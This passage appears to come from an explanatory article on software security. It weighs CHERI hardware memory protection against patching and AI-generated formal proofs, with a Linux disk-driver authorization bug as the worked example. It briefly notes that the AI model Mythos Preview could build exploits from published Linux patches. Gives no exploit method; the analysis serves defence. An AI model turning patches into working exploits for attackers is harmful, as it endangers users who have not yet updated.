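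Publishing a patch also reveals to attackers where the bug was. Mythos Preview's success with known Linux vulnerabilities suggests that an attacker could build exploits from many patches before everyone has installed them. Users who update slowly may then be worse off for a while.

CHERI helps most while a system is waiting for a patch. A memory bug that can only cause a crash is much less dangerous to leave unpatched, whether or not anyone has reported it. This matters especially for embedded devices, which may go years without an update. With fewer urgent memory bugs, maintainers could also spend more time on the missing checks that CHERI can't detect. CHERI and patching complement each other more than they compete, although neither does much for an old device with a logic bug and no updates.

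### Automated proofs

Formal verification goes further than testing because it proves that a program has a certain property for every input the proof covers. It has usually taken a great deal of work. Verifying the small operating system kernel seL4 took about 20 person-years. AI models that write the proofs could greatly reduce that work.

A model might prove that a software library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. On a CHERI machine, this proof largely duplicates the hardware's protection, because the processor would already stop an access outside an object. But stopping the access can crash the program, and the proof rules out that crash too, which matters for flight-control software. If the proven property is strict enough, the proof can also cover errors that CHERI misses, such as overflows within a structure. CHERI, however, protects unverified code as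 well, including whatever calls the library.

Proving that a program authorises its users correctly is different, because someone must first specify who may do what. For the Linux disk driver, the rule might be that no process may add or remove a disk unless it holds the administrative privilege CAP_SYS_ADMIN. A proof tool could then examine every route through the driver and find the missing check. But if whoever wrote the rule had assumed, as the driver's developers did, that the control file's permissions were enough, the proof would succeed and the vulnerability would remain.

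The memory safety rule is almost the same for every C program, so hardware can enforce it without knowing what the program is for. Authorization rules differ for every service and are often known only to the people who run it. An AI model can propose a set of rules from the code and documentation, and Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could reliably distinguish what code was meant to do from what it actually did. Someone who knows the service would still have to confirm the rules, but a short list of rules is easier to check than the thousands of lines of code meant to follow them.
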